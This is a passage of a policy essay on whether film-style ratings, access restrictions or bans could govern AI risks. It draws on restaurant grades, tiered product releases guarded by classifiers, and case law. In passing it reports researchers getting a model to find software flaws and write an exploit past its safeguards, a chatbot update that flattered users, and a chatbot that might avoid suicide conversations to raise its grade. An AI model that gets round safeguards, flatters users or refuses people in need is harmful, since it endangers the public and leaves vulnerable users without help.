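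Sampling works well for common faults, but it will rarely catch one that appears once in a million conversations, and it covers only the subjects the testers raise. A developer might also recognise the test accounts and treat them better. The open test system built by Emmerson and colleagues suggests that much of the work could be automated. It has 1,188 questions, each with six versions, so a full run takes about 7,100 tests per model. Someone must still pay for the weekly tests and write new ones, and if the developer pays, the testers will need protection from its influence.

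Re-rating after incidents uses evidence from real life, including harms nobody thought to test for. Both *San Andreas* and *Oblivion* got their new ratings this way. But someone may have to be harmed before the label changes. Widely used products will also produce more reports than obscure ones, even when the obscure ones are less safe. SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Such a report could trigger a temporary warning on the label while raters investigate.

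A public change log would take little work to maintain, and outside researchers could use it to decide when to repeat their tests. But its usefulness depends on the developer's judgement of what to include, and OpenAI's release notes contained little about the update that made GPT-4o flatter users. Few parents would read a log, and one that described a weakened filter too precisely could help attackers.

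### One update, tested against the rules

Suppose a chatbot for teenagers gets a Moderate risk label on 1 May, valid for 90 days. On 1 June its developer lets it search the web and remember past conversations, without changing its weights.

Adding web search or memory could make the chatbot safer or more dangerous. Web search might find the correct number for a crisis hotline, or a page with instructions for extreme dieting. Memory could help the chatbot notice that a girl who asks about exercise has also been skipping meals, but it could also make the chatbot more inclined to tell her what she wants to hear. Only a new test can show whether Moderate is still the right grade.

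| Rule or remedy | Web search | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Google Play questionnaire | New questionnaire if an answer changes; possibly an internet notice | Probably no response |
| Apple age rating | At least 16+ if users can open any web page in the app | No specific question |
| EU test for outside modifiers | Not triggered, as no training took place | Not triggered |
| SB 53 transparency report | Probably not required | Probably not required |
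| Label tied to the weights | Still appears current | Still appears current |
| Label tied to the whole system | Out of date on 1 June | Out of date on 1 June |
| 90-day expiry | New test due on 30 July | New test due on 30 July |
| Defined changes | Triggered if the list includes new tools | Triggered if the list includes memory |
| Continuous sampling | Common faults probably visible within days | Faults visible only on accounts with a history |
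| Re-rating after incidents | Only after someone reports a problem | Only after someone reports a problem |
| Public change log | Entry on 1 June, but no new grade | Entry on 1 June, but no new grade |

The existing rules mostly do not cover the update. The two legal tests concern the model, which has not changed. If the model poses systemic risk, the EU requires its provider to keep assessing that risk, but this does not give parents a new label. Apple's rule might not cover even the web search, because it depends on whether *users* can browse freely. A chatbot that reads web pages itself and gives users only a summary may not count.

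A label tied to the whole system, combined with a list of changes that require testing, would handle this case best. On 1 June the chatbot's label could change to "rating pending", which the ESRB already uses in advertisements for games it has not finished rating. The raters would then repeat only the tests whose results search or memory could change. If this took 5 days instead of 20, a product with monthly updates would lack a current label for a sixth of the time instead of two thirds.

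The shorter test can miss problems that arise only when two changes are combined. A chatbot might find a bad diet on the web, remember it, and recommend it a month later. The raters would therefore need some tests that use web search and memory together, on accounts with weeks of history. They could keep a stock of such accounts, which would be slow to build but would also help with sampling. Expiry dates would still be useful for changes that the developer did not report or the list did not cover.

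### What remains unsolved for open-weight models

Most of these remedies assume that one company controls the product and can report, change or withdraw it. After an open-weight release, thousands of people may run their own copies. A rating body could give the original files a label and an identifying code, which anyone could use to check whether a copy was identical. A mismatch would show that the copy had been altered, but not whether the change was as minor as corrected spelling or had removed the model's safeguards.

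The ESRB had a similar problem with modifications made by players. In its notice about *Oblivion*, it said that no rating service could consider them when assigning a rating, and advised parents to monitor their children's games. That advice may be reasonable for a topless character, but it offers little protection against a model that someone has retrained to help with cyber attacks, because the victim is outside the attacker's household and can't monitor how the model is used.

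Raters could try to remove the safeguards themselves before release and grade what was left, much as the ESRB decided to rate everything on the San Andreas disc. This grade would be less misleading than a high safeguard grade that any downloader could make meaningless by removing the safeguards. But it would still be only a minimum, because better tools or further training could later give the model abilities that the raters did not find, and by then nobody could relabel every copy.

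Withdrawing a faulty version is just as difficult. The San Andreas patch worked only for players who chose to install it, and when an open-weight developer publishes a safer version, people who want the dangerous one can keep it. The developer also has no live system for raters to sample, and after an incident investigators may not be able to tell which model someone used.

The law also leaves part of this gap open. The EU exempts many free open-source models from the duty to maintain technical documentation, unless they pose systemic risk. Someone who modifies one of these models using less than a third of its original training compute does not normally become a provider. A website that hosts modified models could require a new label for each one, but the rule would apply only there. Nobody has a practical way to keep labels accurate on copies that people share privately.

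## Which AI risks suit a label, and which need restricted access or a ban?

A film rating informs the person who decides whether a child will see the film. But when a hospital loses its patient records to hackers who used an AI model, the hospital has not chosen that model and has had no reason to read its label, however accurate and up to date the label is.

### When a label is enough

The argument for relying on a public label, with no ban or access restriction behind it, has four premises:

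1. The person who chooses the product, or that person's child, bears the harm.
2. The chooser understands the label.
3. The chooser can act on it.
4. The harm is limited, so society can tolerate some bad choices.

Films meet these conditions fairly well. If a mother takes her son to a PG-13 film and regrets it, he may have bad dreams for a few nights, and she can pick a milder film next time. AI products vary widely in how well they meet the conditions. When a product fails to meet one, a label may still help some people, but something else has to control the risk.

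| Risk | Who bears the harm? | Is the label easy to understand? | Can the chooser act on it? | Is the harm limited? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content in a chatbot | The user or the user's child | Yes | Adults can; parents only partly | Usually |
| Emotional dependence in teenagers | The teenager | Partly | Less and less as the attachment grows | Usually, with grave exceptions |
| Help with cyberattacks | Mostly strangers | Yes, for attackers too | The victim cannot | Often not |
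| Help with biological weapons | Mostly strangers | Yes, for attackers too | The victim cannot | No |

Sexual content is the AI risk closest to what film ratings cover. Some adults want a chatbot that writes erotic stories and others want one that refuses, and a short descriptor would help both. It would help parents less, because their teenager can open an account with a chatbot the parents have never heard of. A label also fails when the content involves someone other than the user. If an image generator will undress photographs of real people, a label disclosing this would not warn the people in the photographs, and it would tell potential abusers which product to use.

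Emotional dependence is harder to label because it grows over months and depends on the user as much as on the product. The Youth AI Safety Institute gave ChatGPT for Teens a separate grade of High risk for how it supports human connection. That grade is a reason for caution, but a father can't use it to predict whether his daughter will start to prefer the chatbot to her friends. If she does, she will find the label hard to act on, since changing products would mean giving up a chatbot that remembers what she has confided. Most such attachments probably do little lasting damage, but some parents have blamed a chatbot for a child's suicide. A label can help a family choose a product, but after that the chatbot's design and the parents' controls matter more.

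The first premise fails for cyberattacks. Suppose one model is rated five out of five for breaking into computer networks and another is rated two. A bank's security team would want the higher-rated model, and so would a criminal. A label for weak safeguards would help the criminal even more, because it would identify the model least likely to refuse.

This objection has limits, because skilled attackers can already read the benchmark results that developers publish, so a label would mainly help inexperienced ones. A label would also inform the companies that buy AI systems and the governments that regulate them, and a bad grade might embarrass a developer into improving its safeguards. But victims still couldn't avoid the harm by choosing a different system.

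The fourth premise also fails for biological weapons. A warning that persuades 99 of every 100 people to avoid a frightening film has worked very well. The same success rate would be worthless for a model that can help make a deadly virus if the remaining person wants to make one.

A label also cannot separate good uses of biology from bad ones. ABC News' *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of AI* (2026) describes someone who asked Claude for help with a grant application. The research would have altered the mosquito-borne chikungunya virus to spread more easily and evade the immune system. Anthropic blocked the request, though it accepted that such work could lead to better vaccines as well as a more dangerous virus. Whether a model should help depends on who is asking and whether their laboratory is safe, and a label on the model cannot provide that information.

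### What restaurant grades achieved

Restaurant hygiene grades meet all four premises better than most AI labels could. The diner who sees the grade also bears the risk, an A is easy to understand, there is usually another restaurant nearby, and most food poisoning passes in a few days. If graded labels reduce harm at all, they should reduce it in restaurants.

In November 1997 a Los Angeles television station showed hidden-camera footage of dirty restaurant kitchens on three consecutive evenings. A month later the county voted to require restaurants to display a card with their inspection grade, and the rule took effect on 16 January 1998. A score of 90 or more earned an A. Cities in the county could decide whether to make the cards compulsory, and most did within a year.

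The best-known study of the change is Jin and Leslie's *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003). It used the results of every inspection from 1996 to 1998, quarterly revenue for 13,544 restaurants, and California's hospital admissions from 1995 to 1999. Before the cards, a restaurant's revenue did not respond to changes in its hygiene. Afterwards, an A brought in about 5 percent more revenue than a B. The cards also raised inspection scores by about 5 percent.

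Before grade cards appeared in 1998, restaurant inspection scores formed a smooth curve. Afterward, a large spike formed at exactly 90, the lowest score for an A. Jin and Leslie thought that inspectors were overlooking a violation when a restaurant was a point or two short of an A, so higher scores did not necessarily mean cleaner kitchens.

Jin and Leslie therefore looked at hospital admissions, which lenient inspectors could not affect. In 1998, admissions for food-related digestive illness fell by 13.3 percent in Los Angeles and rose by 3.2 percent in the rest of California. Admissions for other digestive illnesses rose slightly in Los Angeles, so the fall did not reflect a general decline in digestive illness. After adjusting for differences between places and times, they estimated that compulsory cards had reduced food-related admissions by about 20 percent.

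Nearly 30 jurisdictions around the world have since adopted restaurant grades. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) found that officials or commentators cited the 20 percent figure in 61 percent of the adoption debates it identified. The researchers had wanted to use hospital admissions in a trial of restaurant grades around Seattle, but the numbers were so small and erratic that even a 20 percent fall would be hard to detect, and they wondered why the fall had been so clear in Los Angeles.

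They extended the hospital data to cover 1983 to 2009 and added illnesses that doctors and laboratories must report by law. The longer record showed a huge salmonella outbreak in Southern California, which peaked around 1994 and seems to have come mainly from contaminated eggs at a single large ranch. Egg producers responded with testing and vaccination. The outbreak was already fading when Los Angeles introduced its restaurant grade cards, and it faded just as fast in neighboring Orange County, which did not grade restaurants.

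| Reported salmonella cases per 100,000 people | Los Angeles | Orange County |
|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 25.2 | 24.8 |
| 1995 | 23.6 | 25.5 |
| 1996 | 21.0 | 21.0 |
| 1997 | 20.0 | 20.3 |
| 1998 (cards introduced in Los Angeles) | 16.1 | 12.0 |
| 1999 | 11.8 | 11.0 |

Ho and colleagues then ran the original statistical model as if the rest of Southern California had introduced cards in 1998. The model estimated that these imaginary cards cut hospital admissions by about a quarter, roughly the same as its estimate for the real ones. The model had also assumed that food-related and other digestive admissions followed the same trend outside Los Angeles, but Ho and colleagues found that those trends differed. When they dropped this assumption and compared Los Angeles with its neighbours, the effect disappeared.

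In a reply under the same title, Jin and Leslie (2019) defended their finding that admissions fell in Los Angeles relative to the rest of the state. They conceded that the difference was insignificant when they compared the county only with the rest of Southern California, but suggested that the Los Angeles rule might have improved hygiene in neighbouring counties too, perhaps because restaurant chains cleaned up all their kitchens in the region. But that would not easily explain why Orange County improved twice as much as Los Angeles in 1998, or why both counties' rates were already falling in 1996. The outbreak explains both facts, so the reanalysis is more convincing.

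The cards may still have prevented some illness, since an effect smaller than 20 percent could easily go undetected in such erratic data. Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the findings on revenue and inspection scores. Later evidence also suggests that diners respond to hygiene information. *Digitizing Disclosure*, a study with the review website Yelp and the city of San Francisco, found that posting hygiene scores online reduced intentions to buy from low-scoring restaurants by 12 percent, relative to those with higher scores. A prominent alert on the worst restaurants reduced these intentions by a further 9 percent and made a restaurant less likely to receive a second alert.

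Restaurant grades seem to change what customers buy, but nobody has shown convincingly that they prevent hospitalizations. We should expect no better from AI labels, even for risks that users bear themselves. AI labels may also have the same problem with borderline scores. If a B reduces a developer's sales, a rater will feel pressure to raise a score that falls just short of an A.

Labels can also do harm. Ho and colleagues cite a study concluding that report cards for heart surgery made society worse off because of how hospitals selected patients in response. Similarly, a developer whose chatbot is graded on conversations about suicide could improve the score by making the chatbot refuse to discuss the subject, which could leave a desperate teenager with nobody to talk to.

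### One model under two names

On 9 November 2026 Anthropic released a single AI model as two products at the same price. Anyone can use Claude Fable 5.2, which has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. Claude Mythos 5.2 is for organisations that Anthropic has vetted (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

Separate programs called classifiers check conversations with Fable for signs of danger. If they flag a question about hacking, an older model, Opus 4.8, usually answers instead. Flagged questions about biology go to Opus 5. If the safeguards hinder legitimate work, a security company or biology laboratory can apply to have them adjusted, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. Anthropic also keeps users' conversations for 30 days by default to look for misuse.

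A capability label would give Fable and Mythos the same grade because they share an underlying model. The products differ in who can use the model's ability to find software flaws. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* attributes the differences in their test results to Fable's safeguards. Their scores on scientific research tasks were close, at 74.6 percent for Fable and 75.3 percent for Mythos. For a test of finding known software flaws, the company gives only the Mythos score, 89.6 percent.

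This arrangement followed a stricter one. In spring 2026, Anthropic let only a handful of organisations use its first Mythos model because it thought no existing safeguards were good enough for a wider release. Less than three months later, in June, it released Fable 5 to the public, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

Within days, the US government imposed export controls that forced Anthropic to take both Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline. Researchers at Amazon had found a way to make Fable identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code to exploit one. The government lifted the controls after 19 days, and Fable returned with a classifier that Anthropic said blocked the technique more than 99 percent of the time. Anthropic acknowledged to customers that the classifier also blocked more harmless programming requests than before (Poireault,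 2026, *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*).

Biologists had a similar problem. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that in August Anthropic cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85 percent to reduce false alarms, while still barring work in areas such as virology and toxicology. The size of the cut suggests that for two months most of the blocks had stopped questions that Anthropic did not think worth blocking. A warning label would have let those scientists get answers, but it would not have stopped a bioterrorist.

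### How this differs from an R or an X

The R and X ratings also restricted access, but with a much simpler test. A ticket seller only had to judge a customer's age and, for an R film, whether an adult had come too. Anthropic has to decide whether an organisation is honest, does useful work, and can keep its account secure. A dishonest employee at an approved laboratory could still misuse the model, much as an adult could buy a ticket to an R film for someone else's child.

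Age checks at cinemas could also fail far more often without defeating their purpose. In the FTC's last survey, about a quarter of unaccompanied teenagers still managed to buy a ticket to an R-rated film, and observers reasonably saw this as progress. A restriction on Mythos would have failed if a quarter of would-be bioterrorists got access.

On the other hand, a developer can keep checking users after giving them access, while a cinema checks customers only once, at the door. Anthropic can examine every request, notice when someone keeps trying to get around a block, and close the account. It can also give most people an edited version instead of turning them away. The film association ruled out a similar approach when it refused to let *Henry & June* carry two ratings.

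All of this depends on the developer controlling the computers that run the model. The classifiers that guard Fable are separate programs, so someone running a downloaded open-weight model could leave such programs out, and the developer would never see what that person asked. The government got Fable 5 withdrawn by acting against one company, but the same approach could not retrieve copies of an open-weight model from thousands of private computers.

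The developer of an open-weight model can restrict access only before release, by not publishing the weights or by keeping dangerous material out of the training data. Laws against hacking and making weapons still apply after release, but they work mostly by punishing people who are caught.

If an open-weight model with similar abilities appears a year later, restricting a hosted model may also only delay the danger. The delay is still valuable in cybersecurity, because defenders can use the restricted model during that year to find and repair software flaws. It is less valuable in biology, since a vaccine takes much longer to develop and distribute than a software patch.

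### Bans that stayed beside the ratings

Film ratings did not replace every ban. After the industry dropped its own list of forbidden content, state obscenity laws stayed in force, and a rating gave no protection against them. In 1972 a Georgia jury convicted Billy Jenkins, a cinema manager, for showing *Carnal Knowledge*, an R-rated drama about two men's sex lives. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in Jenkins v. Georgia (1974) because it found that the film was not obscene, not because of its R rating. Sexual images of children are illegal regardless of rating.

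The European Union's AI Act of 2024 likewise combines bans with grades. Most of its bans concern what people do with AI rather than what a model can do. Governments and companies may not use AI to score people's social behaviour and then treat them badly in unrelated matters. Employers and schools may not use it to read people's emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. Nobody may build a facial recognition database by collecting photographs indiscriminately from the internet. These bans have applied since February 2025. Violations carry fines of up to €35 million or 7 percent of a company's worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

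The Act grades most other uses by risk. Software that sorts job applications or marks exams is "high-risk", so its provider must test it, document it and allow for human oversight. A chatbot's provider must ensure that users know they are talking to a machine. Providers of most other systems, such as spam filters, have no special duties. The same model could therefore face no special rules in a spam filter, strict rules in a recruitment tool and a ban in a program that detects boredom in office workers' faces.

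These tiers do not work as consumer labels, because they set out companies' obligations and the public rarely sees them. High-risk systems do carry the CE mark, which is also used on toys and kettles, but it shows only that the provider has declared the product compliant, not how risky the product is.

*Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) proposes a similar approach for the most advanced systems. Each tier would combine the likelihood and severity of a harm, and would specify in advance what the developer must do. In one illustration, a 1 percent chance of serious harm is acceptable but a 5 percent chance is not. If no safeguard can reduce the risk enough, the developer should not release the system.

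In such a scheme, the top grade is a ban. This solves the problem of labels guiding attackers, because the grade also triggers safeguards. But Caputo and colleagues concede that some harms are hard to quantify, such as the damage from losing control of an AI, because the possible outcomes vary so much. Where numbers are impossible, they suggest written scenarios. They also point out that companies currently choose for themselves how much risk everyone else must accept.

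The EU's list also bans AI that exploits a person's age to distort their behaviour in a way that is likely to cause significant harm. This might cover some AI that encourages emotional dependence, such as a companion chatbot designed to make children feel guilty for leaving. A regulator would find this difficult to prove, because it would have to show both the distortion and the harm. The ban probably would not cover a chatbot that is merely warm and always available.

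### Should minors be kept off chatbots?

US state legislators had introduced nearly 100 bills on chatbots by August 2026. Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, argues that many of them copy ineffective rules for social media. She wrote it for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank that usually favours light regulation of technology. ITIF opposes checking every user's age, banning chatbots for all minors and setting time limits by law. It prefers disclosure of paid content, rules for conversations about suicide, and controls that parents can easily understand.

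Ambrose also advises against relying on warning labels to teach users about harms, so her position does not support film-style ratings either. She trusts device settings more. Parents could mark a phone or computer as a child's when they set it up, and apps with age-restricted content would have to check for this flag and block the child. Parents would do this only once, and chatbot companies would not need to collect identity documents.

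This would still be an access restriction, but parents would decide whether to switch it on. It would protect adults' privacy and let families make different choices. Its weakness is that it relies on the third premise, that the chooser can act. A flag does nothing when a child uses a friend's phone, or in a home where nobody knows that the child uses chatbots, and the children in those homes may need the most protection.

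The Youth AI Safety Institute wants teenagers kept off ChatGPT until OpenAI can offer a version that suits them. The demand follows from its test results, since parents can hardly rely on alerts that arrive late or not at all. But in a survey by the Institute, two-thirds of Americans aged 9 to 17 had used a chatbot. Keeping teenagers off the most popular one would affect millions who use it without trouble, and some would move to products with weaker protections.

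The two sides disagree partly because they have different products in mind. Teenagers can use a general chatbot for schoolwork as well as to confide in, and barring them takes away both uses. They would lose less if barred from a companion chatbot, which is designed to act as a friend or lover and is more closely connected to the harm. Meta and Character.AI have closed their character chats to minors while keeping other features open to them. Restricting the feature instead of the whole product seems the better rule, provided there is a way to establish users' ages without requiring everyone to show identification.

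### Outlawing superintelligence

On 23 September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill for a much broader ban, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would permanently prohibit anyone from developing or releasing AI above a certain level. It would also pause work on the most advanced systems until a new federal department had written safety rules. Developers would then need the department's approval before release. Some violations could carry up to 20 years in prison, according to *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026).

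The argument for the ban is that labels and access restrictions only address dangers that come from people, who may choose badly or have bad intentions. If a system could escape human control, vetting its users carefully would not help, and the harm might be permanent and affect everyone. Several employees of leading AI companies support the bill. One of them, the OpenAI researcher Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, said that superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong". The chance that it goes extremely right is also an argument against a ban, since a permanent one would give up any cures and discoveries such a system might produce.

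The bill's definition of superintelligence is a serious problem. According to *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary by Sanders and Casar, the bill covers any system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. It also covers systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The second test describes the danger that worries Sanders and Casar, but the first may cover many more systems, because matching people is easier than surpassing them. Anthropic reports that its newest model solved two open problems in the physics of black holes and checked a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem by computer in 30 hours. A prosecutor could argue that models like this already match people across a broad range of tasks, while a developer could point to ordinary office tasks that they still get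 wrong. The Dallas film ordinance failed in court over vaguer wording, but it did not carry the risk of 20 years in prison that this bill does.

A film censor could watch a finished film before forbidding it, but regulators enforcing a ban on developing superintelligence would have to stop a project before there was a system to test. They would need to rely on forecasts or on something they can measure in advance, such as the amount of computing power a company plans to use. Either method would block some harmless projects and might miss a dangerous one that needed less computing power than expected. An American law would also bind only developers within reach of American courts, so a lasting ban would need other countries to adopt it too.

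Cappelletti gave the bill long odds in the Congress that received it, and it will lapse in January 2027 unless it passes first.

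## Who would issue AI ratings, and what would make companies comply?

The Sanders bill would create a federal department to decide which AI systems people may build. A labelling scheme would be milder, but someone would still have to grade the systems, and companies would need a reason to accept the grades. CARA solves both problems for films. Studios submit their finished films and pay for the review, and most cinemas follow its ratings.

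### Four possible raters

An industry body like CARA could grade AI systems, or developers could grade their own. Independent evaluators, including charities, or a government agency could also do the grading.

| Rater | Access to the system | Expertise | Independence | Speed | Answerable to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industry body | Good, if members agree to it | Good, mostly from members | Limited | Moderate | Its members |
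| Developer | Complete | Best | None | Fastest | Its owners |
| Independent evaluator | Often only what customers see | Varies | Depends on who pays | Usually weeks | Its funders and reputation |
| Government agency | By agreement or by law | Depends on hiring | Good towards companies, weaker towards politicians | Depends on staffing | Elected officials and courts |

Developers know the most about their systems and can test them before anyone else has seen them. In August 2026, after only a few days of tests, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra. But such a grade means delays and extra security for the company that awards it, so the company has a reason to be lenient.

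No industry body seems to grade AI systems yet. The closest equivalent to the film association is the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023 to share safety research and agree on good practice. It could set up a rating office like CARA. Mosk explains that the film association's president chooses CARA's chairman after consulting the theatre owners. Mosk thought the studios would keep such an office honest because they most wanted to avoid several competing rating systems or a return to government censors.

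AI companies have more reason than film studios to interfere with the rating office. An R for one studio's thriller barely benefits the other studios, which all expect to release some R films. The big chatbots are close substitutes, so a bad grade for one could send its customers to another. Every choice of test would help some members and hurt others. Members might also agree on tests that suit them all and burden smaller rivals. Wasi and colleagues warn that technical standards have become trade barriers when leading companies captured them.

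Independent evaluators such as the Youth AI Safety Institute and Gray Swan can publish results that a developer dislikes. The Institute tested through ordinary accounts, so it saw what a teenager would see but could not tell whether OpenAI had changed the model between its two rounds of tests. An auditor with access from the company can find out more. SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have each promised the White House that they will hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). The promise is voluntary and sets no deadline for the auditors to finish.

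Some people want many such evaluators to compete. Andrew Freedman, who runs an organisation called Fathom, calls for "a competitive market of independent verifiers" in a statement published by Capitol Releases. Competition might make evaluators quicker and more inventive, but it would also let developers shop around for a better rating. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid agencies to rate their mortgage bonds and could take their business elsewhere if they expected a poor rating. A film producer can't do this, because CARA has no serious competitor. A market of AI evaluators would need some protection against shopping around, such as having a public body assign the evaluator to the developer.

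A government agency avoids that problem and can see secret material. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that the US Commerce Department's AI testing centre has agreements with Google, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI that let it test their models before and after release. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that because there are only about five leading developers, a government could test their models faster and more independently than a new private industry of assessors could. It adds that a testing requirement is effective only if the agency has enough staff to keep up with new models.

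The testing centre, now called CAISSI, is supposed to be an independent division of the Commerce Department, but PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that the centre's staff recently began answering informally to a White House office. A president who wanted to help or punish a particular company could pressure the people who grade its products.

Government testers may also be unable to publish what they find. According to the Brennan Center, an executive order of June 2026 put three agencies, including the National Security Agency, in charge of a classified process for testing models' cyber abilities. Customers can't learn anything from a classified grade, though secrecy is sensible when the results describe how to attack a power grid.

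The choice of rater should depend on the risk. Testing whether a model will help with nerve agents requires secret knowledge and early access, which favours a government agency. Testing how a chatbot treats a lonely 14-year-old requires neither, and a charity has already done it well. An industry body would be the natural choice only for questions in which the companies have no strong stake, such as a common layout for labels.

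### Is there a counterpart to parents' opinion?

CARA's raters try to predict what American parents would think of a film, and CARA doesn't claim to know what harms children. Mosk contrasts it with countries where government classifiers need special training. His own raters' other jobs included cabinetmaker, hairdresser and postal worker. He considered them as capable as anyone of predicting parents' views, and he was probably right.

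The same panel could help rate a children's chatbot. Parents' views deserve great weight in deciding whether a chatbot should flirt with a 15-year-old, or tell her mother that she has been asking about diets. Testers would need to check whether the chatbot actually alerts the mother.

Public opinion can't settle how likely a model is to cause harm through cyberattacks or biological weapons, but it has some bearing on how much risk is acceptable. Suppose experts estimate that releasing a model adds a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of an attack that kills thousands. Whether to accept that risk in return for faster medical research is a value judgement, and microbiologists have no special authority over it.

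Definitions of catastrophic AI risk currently differ. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) counted a risk as catastrophic if it could kill at least 10,000 people or cause $100 billion in damage. The FRONTIER Act, a bill before Congress, set the threshold at 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026). In the version summarized there, a developer's precautions are adequate if they ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Two honest evaluators could reach opposite conclusions about the same model under this test if one valued a new cancer drug more highly than the other.

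Expert judgement is the nearest substitute for the parents. Alaga and colleagues propose grading companies' safety policies from A to F. One of their three methods is a Delphi study, in which experts grade separately, discuss their reasons at a workshop and may then change their grades. CARA's raters also vote before they talk. But CARA's panel tries to predict an opinion, which a survey can check, while the experts try to judge whether a policy would prevent a disaster that has never happened. Alaga and colleagues acknowledge that many of their criteria are hard to measure objectively and that graders may struggle to tell the six grades apart.

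### What could play the part of the cinemas?

When Mosk wrote, about 85 percent of cinemas used the ratings to decide whom to admit. Their enforcement did not have to be perfect, because a new film in 1968 had few other ways to reach the public, whereas an AI system has many.

App stores seem the closest equivalent to the cinemas that enforced film ratings. Apple and Google control most of what people install on their phones, they already display age ratings, and they could refuse any chatbot without an independent grade. But they couldn't stop people from using the same chatbot on its website, or businesses from connecting their own software directly to a model. Google also makes its own chatbot, so it would be deciding whether to allow its competitors' apps.

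Cloud providers rent out the computers that many AI systems run on, and some resell other companies' models. A large provider could refuse to host ungraded models. This would reach business software that never appears in an app store, but not developers that own their data centres or small open-weight models that run on a laptop. Some of the biggest cloud companies develop AI themselves, so they too would be judging rivals. If several of them agreed to exclude ungraded models, they would risk an antitrust lawsuit for organising a boycott.

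Business and government buyers may have the most influence, because a hospital or ministry can write a requirement into its contract. Wasi and colleagues point to the component lists that accompany some software. An American executive order and later purchasing rules made these lists a standard requirement for suppliers, without an international treaty. A government that bought only graded AI systems could make labels standard in the same way, and many developers would find it easier to sell the same graded system to every customer than to maintain a separate government version. But purchasing rules don't cover products that people get without buying them, such as a free chatbot used by a teenager or a model downloaded by a criminal.

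Insurers could charge more to cover a company that uses ungraded AI, or decline to cover it. Unlike app stores and developers, they have a financial interest in accurate grades, because an insurer that relies on a grade that is too favorable pays for the mistake. Their influence depends on liability, since there is little to insure if courts rarely make developers pay for the harm their models do to third parties. No insurer is large enough to cover a pandemic, and insurers can also exclude AI from their policies altogether, which protects them without making AI safer.

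All four could work at the same time. Together they would cover most ordinary uses of AI by companies and families, but not private copies of open-weight models.

### Governments cannot simply borrow a private rating

A legislature could try to save itself work by giving a private rating legal force. Several American governments tried this with film ratings, and two federal courts stopped them in 1970.

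Pennsylvania banned showing trailers for films unsuitable for children before films that were suitable, and used the association's ratings to determine which films were suitable. The association itself sued, and in MPAA v. Specter the court struck the law down as too vague, finding that the rating office had no defined standards for its judgements. Kenosha, Wisconsin, used the same ratings in an ordinance to keep minors out of certain films. In Engdahl v. City of Kenosha, the city conceded that it did not know what standards, if any, the association used. The court blocked the ordinance because a private organisation was in effect deciding what the law prohibited.

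Mosk writes that the rating system has prevailed in every legal challenge. These defeats are consistent with that, since governments lost the cases and the ratings stayed in use as a private scheme. Loose standards that suit a private panel of parents are a defect in a criminal law.

A state that banned under-18s from any chatbot rated High by Common Sense Media would face the same objection. The state could instead write its own definition of a dangerous chatbot, allow appeals to a court, and treat the charity's tests as evidence. The definition would have to be clearer than the one in the Dallas ordinance that the Supreme Court struck down in 1968.

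Voluntary ratings can also make it harder for a government to legislate. A 2005 California law banned the sale of violent video games to minors and required an "18" label on the box. The Supreme Court struck it down 7–2 in Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association (2011). Justice Antonin Scalia wrote that games are protected speech and that California had not shown that they cause harm. He added that the industry's own ratings, which shops mostly enforced, already did much to help parents, and that filling the "modest gap" that remained could hardly be a compelling reason to restrict speech.

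Justice Stephen Breyer, in dissent, thought the gap was larger. He cited the FTC's finding that a fifth of the teenagers it sent to stores could still buy M-rated games, and that nearly half could do so at one national chain.

An AI company could use Brown in the same way, arguing that its voluntary label makes a ban for minors unnecessary. The argument would be strongest for stories and role-play and weakest for help with an attack, where lawmakers have a much more pressing reason to prevent harm. Courts also haven't settled how far a chatbot's output counts as speech. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida, hearing a mother's lawsuit against Character.AI over her son's suicide, declined to treat the chatbot's output as speech at that early stage of the case.

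### Can the law make a company print its grade?

The First Amendment limits a government's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them. A law requiring developers to display an AI grade would therefore need to satisfy the rules on compelled disclosure.

The most permissive rule comes from Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel (1985). An Ohio lawyer had advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they might owe court costs. The Supreme Court let the state require him to disclose that possibility. Under Zauderer, a government may make a business disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about its services if the requirement is reasonably related to preventing deception and is not unduly burdensome. Lower courts have since accepted other purposes, such as telling shoppers where their meat comes from.

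The Court showed the limits of this rule in NIFLA v. Becerra (2018). California had required licensed pregnancy centres, many of them opposed to abortion, to post a notice that the state offered free or low-cost services, including abortion. The Court ruled five to four that the Zauderer standard did not apply, because the notice concerned the state's services rather than the centres' own, and because abortion was a controversial subject. Unlicensed centres had to state in their advertisements, in as many as 13 languages, that they had no licence, and the Court found this unduly burdensome. But it said it was not questioning long-accepted health and safety warnings.

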